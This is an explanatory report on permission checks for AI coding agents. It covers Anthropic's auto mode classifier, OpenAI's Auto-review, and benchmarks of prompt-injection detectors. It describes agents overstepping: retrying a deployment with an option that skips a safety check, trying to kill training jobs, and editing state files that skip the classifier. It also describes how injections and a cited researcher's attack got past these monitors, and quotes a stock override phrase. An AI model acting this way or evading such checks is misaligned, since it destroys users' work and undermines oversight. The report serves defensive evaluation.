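Many users go further and turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system) run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks disabled. OpenAI saw similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything because a Python script can do whatever its author likes.

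A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, which reduces the need to ask the user for approval. But someone has to configure it for each new capability, and Anthropic notes that any task needing network access breaks the isolation. Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which software approves or blocks actions for the user. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that, from version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode.

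### What auto mode does with each tool call

Auto mode checks what the agent reads as well as what it does. A probe scans tool outputs, and the software puts a warning before any suspicious output, reminding the agent what the user asked for. The agent still receives the output, so a false alarm doesn't deprive it of information it may need.

Tool calls fall into three tiers, and only the third reaches a classifier.

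| Tier | Actions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading files, searching text and other tools that cannot change anything, plus actions the user's own rules allow | None |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | None |
| 3 | Shell commands, web fetches, outside services, handing work to another agent, and changes to files elsewhere | Two-stage classifier |

Anthropic exempts file edits in the project from the classifier's check because they are routine and the developer can review them later through version control, which records each change. It also suspends any user rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket permission for Python, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the classifier.

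#### The two stages

The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version. In stage 1, it is instructed to block when in doubt and outputs one token, yes or no. If it blocks, stage 2 runs the same model on the same text, but the final instruction is to reason carefully before deciding. Because only that instruction differs, stage 2 can reuse nearly all of stage 1's computation on the prompt. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous content are also a cascade, but here both stages use the same model.

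The prompt describes how to judge an action. The classifier first compares it with more than twenty block rules, then looks for an exception, and then considers whether the user authorised it. The block rules cover four broad kinds of harm:

- destroying data or sending it out, for example by deleting cloud storage in bulk;
- weakening security, for example by disabling logs;
- trusting something without a reason, such as running code from an unknown project;
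- bypassing reviews or affecting other people, for example by changing a shared service.

The exceptions are narrow and include installing software that the project already lists as a requirement. An operator can edit the rules and exceptions. By default, the classifier treats only the user's current code repository as trusted, but an operator can add the company's own servers and storage.

The prompt tells the classifier to judge an action's real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script contains, and it treats several commands joined together as one action. It interprets the user's permission strictly. A request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a project's code) does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and the question "can we fix this?" does not authorise a fix. Anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised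 until the user says otherwise.

In two of Anthropic's examples, nobody had attacked the agent. In one, an agent tried to post a script on a public code-sharing site to get help with debugging. Auto mode would block the post as a data leak because the user might have considered the script confidential. In the other, an agent whose deployment had failed a safety check tried again with an option that skips the check.

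#### Why the classifier sees so little

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which protects it from manipulation. Adding tool outputs and the agent's messages also made it perform worse on Anthropic's test set of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects this is because a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's own framing less influence. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

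Leaving out tool outputs also withholds facts from the classifier, and Anthropic has since restored some of them in a controlled form. Before the agent uploads code, Anthropic's software checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the software gives the classifier the current state of the repository. The classifier gets these facts from the software, without the surrounding text that a stranger could have written.

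The user's messages strongly affect which actions are allowed. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much agent defences allow, got Claude Code to propose particular tool calls by placing the instruction in the system prompt, and recorded whether auto mode allowed them. When the same instruction came from the user, auto mode allowed every call. That suits a coding agent whose user owns the project, but a shop that copied the design for customer service would let customers authorise their own refunds. Such a shop would do better to use something like Anthropic's "hard denies", which are actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, that the classifier is meant to refuse even when the user asks for them. Administrators can add their own.

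### Subagents and blocked actions

An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. In the subagent's conversation, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, which could defeat the comparison with the user's request. If a hijacked main agent told a subagent to delete a database, the deletion would look fully authorised. Auto mode's classifier therefore checks the instructions at the handover, when it can still compare them with what the user wrote, and can block the handover.

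A second check runs when the subagent finishes, because something the subagent read may have hijacked it. The classifier reviews all the subagent's actions. If it finds a problem, the software puts a warning in front of the results but still passes them on.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool output, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not work around the block. After a wrong refusal, the agent usually has to retry once. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, as in an automated job, it ends the session. This limit makes it harder for a hijacked agent to keep trying variations of a blocked action until one is allowed.

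Anthropic uses auto mode internally and describes several actions that auto mode blocked. In one session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and to queue deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

### Anthropic's March 2026 figures

Anthropic ran the first tests itself, on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | Stage 1 alone | Both stages |
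|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage 1 would block about 850 of the 10,000 real calls. Stage 2 cleared all but about 40 of those, but it also cleared some dangerous actions that stage 1 had caught, including 39 of the 57 data thefts that got through. Stage 1 missed the other 18. Stage 2 also caused about 60% of the misses on overeager actions.

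In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the prompt but found no version that did more good than harm.

The 17% is an uncertain figure because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, a range that should contain the true rate about 95% of the time:

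(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 9/52 = 0.173 and n = 52,

(0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074 = 0.094 to 0.297

The true miss rate on actions of this kind could be from about 9% to 30%. This range accounts only for chance variation in the sample. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or the company flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned stage 1 on these cases, so the miss rate could be higher on new ones.

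Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a large improvement for people who had turned off all checks and arguably a step back for people who carefully read every prompt.

### People compared with the classifier

Few people read every permission prompt carefully, according to a study that Anthropic funded and published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command but never ran it.

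The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed the other 116. Adding one of these testers as a second reviewer would have stopped only 6 of those, because the testers approved the remaining 110.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length, which is good evidence for approval fatigue among the testers.

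The 13.6% is less certain as an estimate of how developers behave at work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so a mistake could not harm their own projects, which may have made them careless. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. The 89% applies only to obviously dangerous commands, and Anthropic published no false positive rate for this study. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the classifier is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands.

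Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, including only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded how much harm each action caused and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would produce a gap even if both checks were equally good.

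Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a harder test with Anthropic in a two-week pilot. It inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and shared the ones that succeeded. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and unseen attacks. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

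### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex works in a sandbox, and Auto-review checks only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary, such as a blocked network request or an edit outside the permitted folders. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes a second agent that receives each request and decides whether the action should run. Auto-review's policy allows low-risk actions and high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

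The reviewer receives more than Anthropic's classifier. Besides the user's messages and the tool calls, it gets relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. For a job the user never named, the reviewer could therefore learn that the agent had found it through a search and check who owned it. But it also reads text that strangers may have written, and OpenAI reports that red-team testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

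After a refusal, Codex must look for a safer way or ask the user. It stops after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews in the same turn. A user can approve one retry of a blocked action, but the reviewer checks the retry too, and the policy may still forbid it.

Trębacz and colleagues work at OpenAI, which ran these tests itself. In their example from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, Codex found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three. With manual approval, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

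The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved. Its false positive rate would be 0.9% if the users had been right, but approval fatigue may have led them to approve requests they should have refused. On synthetic tests, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers only attacks that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When OpenAI included deletions and tampering with data, the rate fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not very serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decision.

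Neither company's figures show which design is better, because the actions, the policies and the definitions of a dangerous action all differ. The reviewer can't catch harm done inside the sandbox, because those actions aren't sent for review.

### An injection test of both products

Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, which wrote 72 scenarios with indirect injections and kept them from Anthropic. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the loss of private data. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times on the versions of both products available in July 2026.

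| Agent | Checks disabled | With automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, but these models also resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09% success rate without auto mode is an average over the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. The test is therefore weak evidence of how many injections auto mode stops when the model itself fails. The Codex figures are more informative about an approval step, since Auto-review reduced successes from about 137 to 42, roughly 70%.

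The true success rate could also be above zero, even though no attempt succeeded. If all 720 attempts were independent, it could be as high as 0.4%. But each scenario was run ten times, and if those runs always gave the same result, the test would amount to 72 attempts and the upper limit would be about 4%.

Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the comparison. Earlier tests of browsing agents showed that attackers do much better when they revise their text after each failure. The test also used its own browser connection instead of either company's. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review before the results came out.

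Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack whose harmful step looks like an ordinary part of the project's set-up. Later that month, his *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) covered a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said one attack got past auto mode in about 80% of a small number of trials.

### When the request is ambiguous

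The least favourable results for auto mode come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich), which tested mistakes instead of attacks. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The researchers ran the requests on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

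Each request has a clear purpose but may not specify the exact target. For example, a user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster where other people's jobs have nearly the same names. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many targets they could match and whether they concern a test system or a live one. A fixed rule determines which targets the user has authorised, and a language model then labels each action as safe or unsafe. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

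| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Anthropic reported 17% and 0.4%, respectively. Two features of the benchmark explain much of the difference.

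File edits inside the project folder never reach the classifier. In the benchmark, that folder contained files recording the state of the system, such as the list of running jobs. When the agent could not find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored object, it often edited those files directly. In one traced example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel a colleague's job, but an edit removing the same job from the list went through. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the check. Anthropic's argument that version control makes such edits reviewable is weaker here, because the system may act on the changed file before anyone reviews it.

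The exempt edits explain only about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two results, since the miss rate is still 70.3% without them. The requests are the larger cause. Authorised and unauthorised targets appear side by side, and the classifier has to decide whether "my stale job" includes a particular job without receiving the search result that shows who owns it. Ji and colleagues suspect that it relies on how sweeping a command looks. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the user had named a single target and 77.6% when the wording covered the most targets, though differences between the four kinds of task explain part of this trend.

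The classifier was stricter on live systems than on test systems, but not much more accurate. It missed fewer unsafe actions (74.7%, compared with 88.1% on test systems) but blocked more safe ones (34.8%, compared with 9.2%). Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with no checks. Most of that small gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the classifier stopped unauthorised restarts of live systems.

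Ji and colleagues say their result is not comparable with Anthropic's 17% because they built a stress test around unclear permission, while Anthropic used mistakes from ordinary work. Neither figure is a general miss rate. A developer who gives precise instructions in a private project will probably see fewer misses than AmPermBench found. A team that gives an agent vague instructions about shared systems may see a rate closer to the benchmark's, because those instructions leave permission similarly unclear. The tests date from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the environment.

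The set-up of *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) confirms that file edits inside the working folder still skip the classifier. The paper proposes an approver that considers a command's consequences as well as its text, in a system that can undo a command the approver rejects. This could help with deleted files and altered job lists, but no software can recall a customer list once the agent has emailed it.

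## How many attacks do detectors miss, and why do published scores look better?

A detector's miss rate on one set of attacks is a poor guide to its miss rate on another. Meta reports that the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, its small text classifier, detects 97.5% of attacks when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the threshold the same way on a public dataset of direct injections, and the same model detected only 46.8% of attacks.

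### One threshold, four kinds of attack

Biswas's single-author preprint tests three detectors: both versions of Prompt Guard 2 and a classifier from the security company Protect AI. For each one, Biswas set the threshold at the score that 1% of the dataset's harmless prompts exceeded, then kept it for every other collection. An operator who picks a threshold on a public benchmark and then deploys the detector does much the same. The table gives the share of attacks each detector missed.

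| Attacks | Number | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 263 | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Scams and misinformation inserted in documents | 60 | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Instructions in documents that change how the model answers | 150 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

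All three did best on jailbreaks and worst on instructions placed at the end of an email or table, such as a request to translate or encode the answer. Some of these misses follow from the detectors' design. Meta counts only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions as malicious, so it didn't train Prompt Guard 2 to flag a bare request to answer in another language, even though obeying one lets a stranger change the agent's output.

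Only about four harmless prompts determined each threshold, because the first dataset contains just 399 of them. At its threshold, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 16.6% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak collection, which makes its 1.0% miss rate less impressive. Protect AI's classifier missed more of the jailbreaks but flagged only 1.3% of the harmless prompts.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

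Developers usually measure a detector on examples they held back from training. In cross-validation, a common form of this, they shuffle their data, divide it into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. The test examples are new to the detector, but they come from the same datasets as the training examples. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes that overlap:

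1. Researchers collect many datasets of attacks and harmless texts.
2. They set one whole dataset aside and train the detector on all the others.
3. The detector scores every text in the dataset that it has not seen.
4. The researchers return that dataset to the pool, set the next one aside and train a new detector from scratch.
5. When every dataset has had its turn, they combine the scores and calculate the error rates.

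This estimates how well a detector would work on a new source of text. An online shop's operator needs that estimate because no benchmark contains the shop's mail.

In 2026 a group of researchers ran both tests on 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples. The attacks included jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. The harmless texts included office emails and everyday instructions. The detector was a linear probe, which on Llama-3.1-8B read 4,096 activations at the end of the user's message.

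| Model the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked about 4 in 1,000 pairs of attack and harmless text wrongly under cross-validation, and 88 in 1,000 on a dataset it had not seen in training.

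The drop in accuracy varied widely between datasets. On the password attacks, the probe's accuracy was 99.5% when its training data included other examples from the same source and 79.4% when it did not. On a mixed collection called SafeGuard, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples, so the gaps are approximate.

Cross-validation did not predict where the probes would fail. The Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-2B probes both scored almost perfectly in cross-validation. When InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attacks planted in tool outputs, was left out of training, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of its attacks and the Qwen probe detected none.

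Even the lower scores may be too high. About a tenth of the texts, all harmless, had an exact duplicate in another dataset, so the probe's training data included some texts from the datasets that were meant to be new to it. The attacks in the test also weren't adapted to evade the probe.

### How a detector learns the dataset instead of the attack

Training makes a detector rely more on any feature that separates the texts labelled as attacks from the rest, even one unrelated to manipulation. Such features arise easily because 12 of the 18 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts.

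The password attacks are the clearest case. Every sample is an attack, and every sample begins with the same system prompt, which gives the model a secret password and forbids the model to reveal it. A detector can label all of them correctly by recognising the system prompt, regardless of what the attacker wrote. A detector could likewise learn from thousands of harmless office emails that text laid out as an email is safe. It would then do well on other office emails but miss the false notice from management that a customer emails to the shop.

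The researchers trained a second classifier on the model's internal states to name the dataset that a text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, while guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into many simpler signals, called features, that people can sometimes interpret. One feature, for example, responds to toxic role-play. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the detector, 14 lost more than half of their weight when the researchers left datasets out of training. The researchers call these features shortcuts. Six of the 14 separated attacks from harmless texts well in the pooled data, so a developer who checked only the pooled data would have trusted them. Other reasonable cut-offs give between 7 and 28 shortcuts.

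Deleting all 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried the same information. The researchers therefore do not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. They found better evidence by removing the 16 directions in the model's activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The result suggests that the signals marking a dataset partly overlap with the signals marking an attack, which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other. The best of the seven remedies the researchers tried raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

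Part of the gap may exist simply because the datasets define attacks differently, so leaving one out can remove a whole type of attack from the training data. The researchers tested this by leaving out entire categories. Accuracy on plainly harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with the whole category left out, while accuracy on jailbreaks hardly changed, from 70.8% to 69.8%.

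### Familiar prompts

Public test prompts can also end up in a detector's training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared models' results on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones that its researchers wrote for the study. Every model did substantially worse on the new prompts. Training on the published prompts would explain this, but 145 is a small sample and the new prompts may have been harder.

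Paraphrases create a similar problem. Developers often enlarge a dataset by having a language model reword each attack several times. If one version goes into the training data and another into the test data, the detector's score is inflated because it has effectively seen the test text before. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept all versions of a text on the same side of the split and still found F1 scores above 0.98 on held-out data. They then tested the detectors on unfamiliar subject areas. One detector, a fine-tuned version of the small model DistilBERT, caught only 43.5% of attacks in the programming category but nearly all of them in the others. Such a detector would protect a coding agent poorly, however good its overall score.

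### Four detectors on the same attacks

The 18-dataset study also compared its probe with the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and an LLM judge. Llama Guard 3 is a 2024 Meta model that sorts conversations into categories of harm. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B with a short instruction to classify each text as safe or unsafe. The probe used the same model's activations and a strict threshold of 0.9, with each dataset left out of training in turn. The table shows the share of each type of attack that each detector caught.

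| Type of attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | LLM judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Indirect injections in emails, code and tables | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Injections in an agent's tool outputs | not tested | not tested | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
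| Collections of several types | 54.5% | 38.8% | 73.8% | 74.9% |
| **Harmless texts flagged** | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard 3 caught nearly all the plainly harmful requests, which Meta trained it to recognise, but only about a quarter of the indirect injections. The shop's operator would need it to catch injections, and a planted request to refund a stranger fits no category of harm. The researchers could not run Llama Guard 3 or Prompt Guard 2 on the tool-output attacks because neither accepts the tool descriptions in these samples. An operator can still give either detector the text of a tool output on its own.

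Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on the password attacks may overstate how well it detects them. The researchers gave it the whole conversation, including the system prompt that all these samples share, and the benchmark has no harmless samples with that prompt. A detector that reacted to the system prompt alone would also score 100%.

The probe caught the largest share of three of the six types, including both kinds of injection, but it flagged about nine times as many harmless texts as Prompt Guard 2. When the researchers raised the probe's threshold to match Prompt Guard 2's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it caught 20.4% of jailbreaks and 20.5% of indirect injections, fewer than Prompt Guard 2 did. At Llama Guard 3's false-alarm rate of 3.0%, the probe caught 55.6% and 60.4%, about twice as many as Llama Guard 3. The best choice of detector therefore depends on how many false alarms an operator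 can tolerate.

A detection rate without a false positive rate can mislead even more. The researchers also tested a classifier from the company deepset that caught at least 96.6% of each type of attack but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

#### One judge, four prompts

The researchers gave the same judge four different prompts and ran each on about 10,000 texts, which contained indirect injections and harmless material.

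| Judge's prompt | Indirect injections detected | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction, as in the comparison above | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the judge to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The judge's 7.1% in the earlier table and its 11.0% here come from different samples. Naming the threat improved both columns, so the short instruction was a poor prompt. The security analyst prompt mostly made the judge more suspicious. Its 18.9% is an average that includes a rate of 91.1% on harmless emails from one dataset, so a shop that used this prompt on its support mailbox could flag almost every email.

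A published result for an LLM judge therefore applies only to the prompt and model tested. Llama-3.1-8B is also a small model from 2024, so the comparison does not show how well current judges would do.

### What filtering does to an agent's work

Detection rates don't measure what happens to the user's task when a detector intervenes. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) measured both in *RAISED*. They ran the larger Prompt Guard 2 on every new tool output and, if it classified an output as an injection, replaced the whole output with a notice that data had been omitted.

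The evaluation used two benchmarks that plant injections in tool outputs, then check the final state of the simulated environment to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo covers office work, banking, travel and messaging. AgentDyn covers shopping, GitHub and daily life, with longer tasks. It also includes legitimate third-party instructions that the agent has to follow, so text that tells the agent what to do is not necessarily an attack.

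| Agent's model | Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the filter | Tasks completed under attack, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | AgentDojo | 39.5% → 16.1% | 64.0% → 42.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | AgentDyn | 53.4% → 37.9% | 55.5% → 34.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | AgentDojo | 11.7% → 5.7% | 39.9% → 35.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | AgentDyn | 17.6% → 12.8% | 19.6% → 15.7% |
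| Qwen3.8-27B | AgentDojo | 5.8% → 2.7% | 80.0% → 58.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | AgentDyn | 4.2% → 3.3% | 64.8% → 47.7% |

On AgentDojo, successful attacks fell to 41–49% of their previous number, close to the 43% in Meta's own test on the same benchmark. On AgentDyn, they fell only to 71–79%.

When there was no attack, the filter changed the share of completed tasks by less than two points, so testing only clean tasks would have shown almost no loss of performance. Under attack, the filter discarded useful information along with the injection. If the shop's agent searched the mailbox and got the customer's email and an attacker's in one tool output, it would lose both.

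Whether the filter is worth using depends on how easily attackers can mislead the model. In 100 attacked AgentDojo tasks, the filter prevented about 23 successful attacks on Gemma and left 21 more tasks unfinished. On Qwen it prevented 3 and also left 21 more unfinished. An operator might still use the filter on Qwen if each attack could expose the customer list. But vandals could then easily stop the agent from working by planting text that triggers the filter. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this problem by adding a warning and leaving the output in place, although the agent still reads the injection.

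Dhouib and colleagues built the comparison to test their own training method, which teaches a model to respond as if the injection were not there. The training reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma in AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%. These attacks were fixed in advance, so the result does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the trained model.

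### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. A low miss rate on fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector would withstand a capable attacker who can keep trying.

Nasr and colleagues are security researchers who set out to defeat particular defences, so their result does not measure how many ordinary attacks get through. Khodayari and colleagues found that most people who plant injections on websites copy them from a few dozen templates. An agent that only summarises public pages will mostly meet these copied injections. An agent that can move money or read private records is worth a determined attacker's time, so its operator should not plan around the miss rate for copied text. Automation also narrows the gap between researchers and ordinary attackers,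 because an attacker with a good tool needs less skill.

### Does text detection have a ceiling?

OpenAI argues that better filters will not solve the problem. It reports that the most effective attacks on real systems increasingly resemble social engineering. Its example, reported by outside researchers in 2025, is an email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. The email listed ordinary office tasks and claimed that the recipient's assistant was authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack succeeded half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails. OpenAI says that "AI firewalls", which classify text before an agent reads it, do not usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind.

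The argument is strongest when an attacker's text could equally well have come from an honest person. Suppose that a share q of the attacks on the shop consists of emails that look exactly like ordinary customers' mail, such as a false claim that a lamp arrived broken. A detector that reads only the text must flag these attacks at the same rate α as honest mail. Even if it catches every other attack, its detection rate cannot exceed

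(1 − q) + q · α

If 30% of attacks are of this kind and the detector flags 1% of honest mail, it can catch at most 0.70 + 0.003, or about 70%, of attacks. More training data or a larger model cannot raise that limit. The operator would have to flag more honest mail or give the detector other information, such as the courier's delivery record.

Nobody has measured q for real traffic, and OpenAI publishes no detection rates to support its claim. A judge with a suitable policy might flag the email in OpenAI's own example, because it addresses the assistant and claims an authorisation that its sender has no power to give. The limit applies only to detectors that read the text alone. A check on the agent's actions can compare the requested step with what the user asked for.

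OpenAI advises limiting the damage that a successful attack can do. It describes an attack as needing a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. At the shop, the support mailbox is a source, and outgoing email and refunds are sinks. Scanning the mailbox protects only the source. OpenAI also guards a sink in ChatGPT with Safe Url, a mechanism designed to detect when the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. The software then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url is a kind of detector too, but it examines where information is going, so the attacker's wording matters much less.

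Many attacks may be less well developed, and text filters can stop some of these. Dhouib and colleagues also tested Prompt Guard 2 on InjecAgent, whose enhanced version adds a stock phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. With Nemotron as the agent's model, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 33.7% to 0.2% in the enhanced version, but only from 26.7% to 24.7% in the basic version, which lacks the phrase. The filter is thus very effective against a common kind of attack but nearly useless when that attack lacks the obvious phrase.

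How much protection this adds depends on the model. Without a filter, the enhanced attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Gemma and 0.0% against Qwen. Stopping crude injections prevents little harm for these models, because they would not have followed the injected instructions anyway. A company that runs a smaller or older model gains more from a filter.

A filter also supplies warnings, and these are useful even when the model would have ignored the attack. A refusal by the model may leave no trace that anyone reviews, while a flag can tell the operator which account or web page the text came from. A weak detector can do this if the attacker keeps trying. Suppose that it catches only 10% of attempts and that a customer sends the shop's agent 20 of them. If the detector's errors were independent, the chance of at least one flag would be

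1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

Twenty rewordings of one idea are not independent, so the real chance would be lower. The calculation is also not reassuring about planted text, because an attacker can refine an email against a similar agent elsewhere and send it to the shop only once.

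## How many harmless requests are flagged, and where should the threshold be set?

Nearly everything a deployed detector checks is harmless, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

### The base rate

Suppose the online shop's agent receives 1,000,000 messages, 100 of which are attacks. The base rate, the share of traffic that is an attack, is 0.01%. A detector with a 90% detection rate flags 90 of the attacks. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless messages. Only 90 of its roughly 10,090 flags are real attacks, so its precision is 0.9%. If its false positive rate is 0.05% instead, it flags about 500 harmless messages, and its precision is 15%.

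The general formula follows from Bayes' rule:

precision = π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · f)

Here π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. When attacks are this rare, lowering f can improve precision far more than raising d. If the detector caught all 100 attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, its precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of the flags to be real attacks, f would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless message in 11,000. To be 95% confident of that rate, an operator would have to test about 33,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

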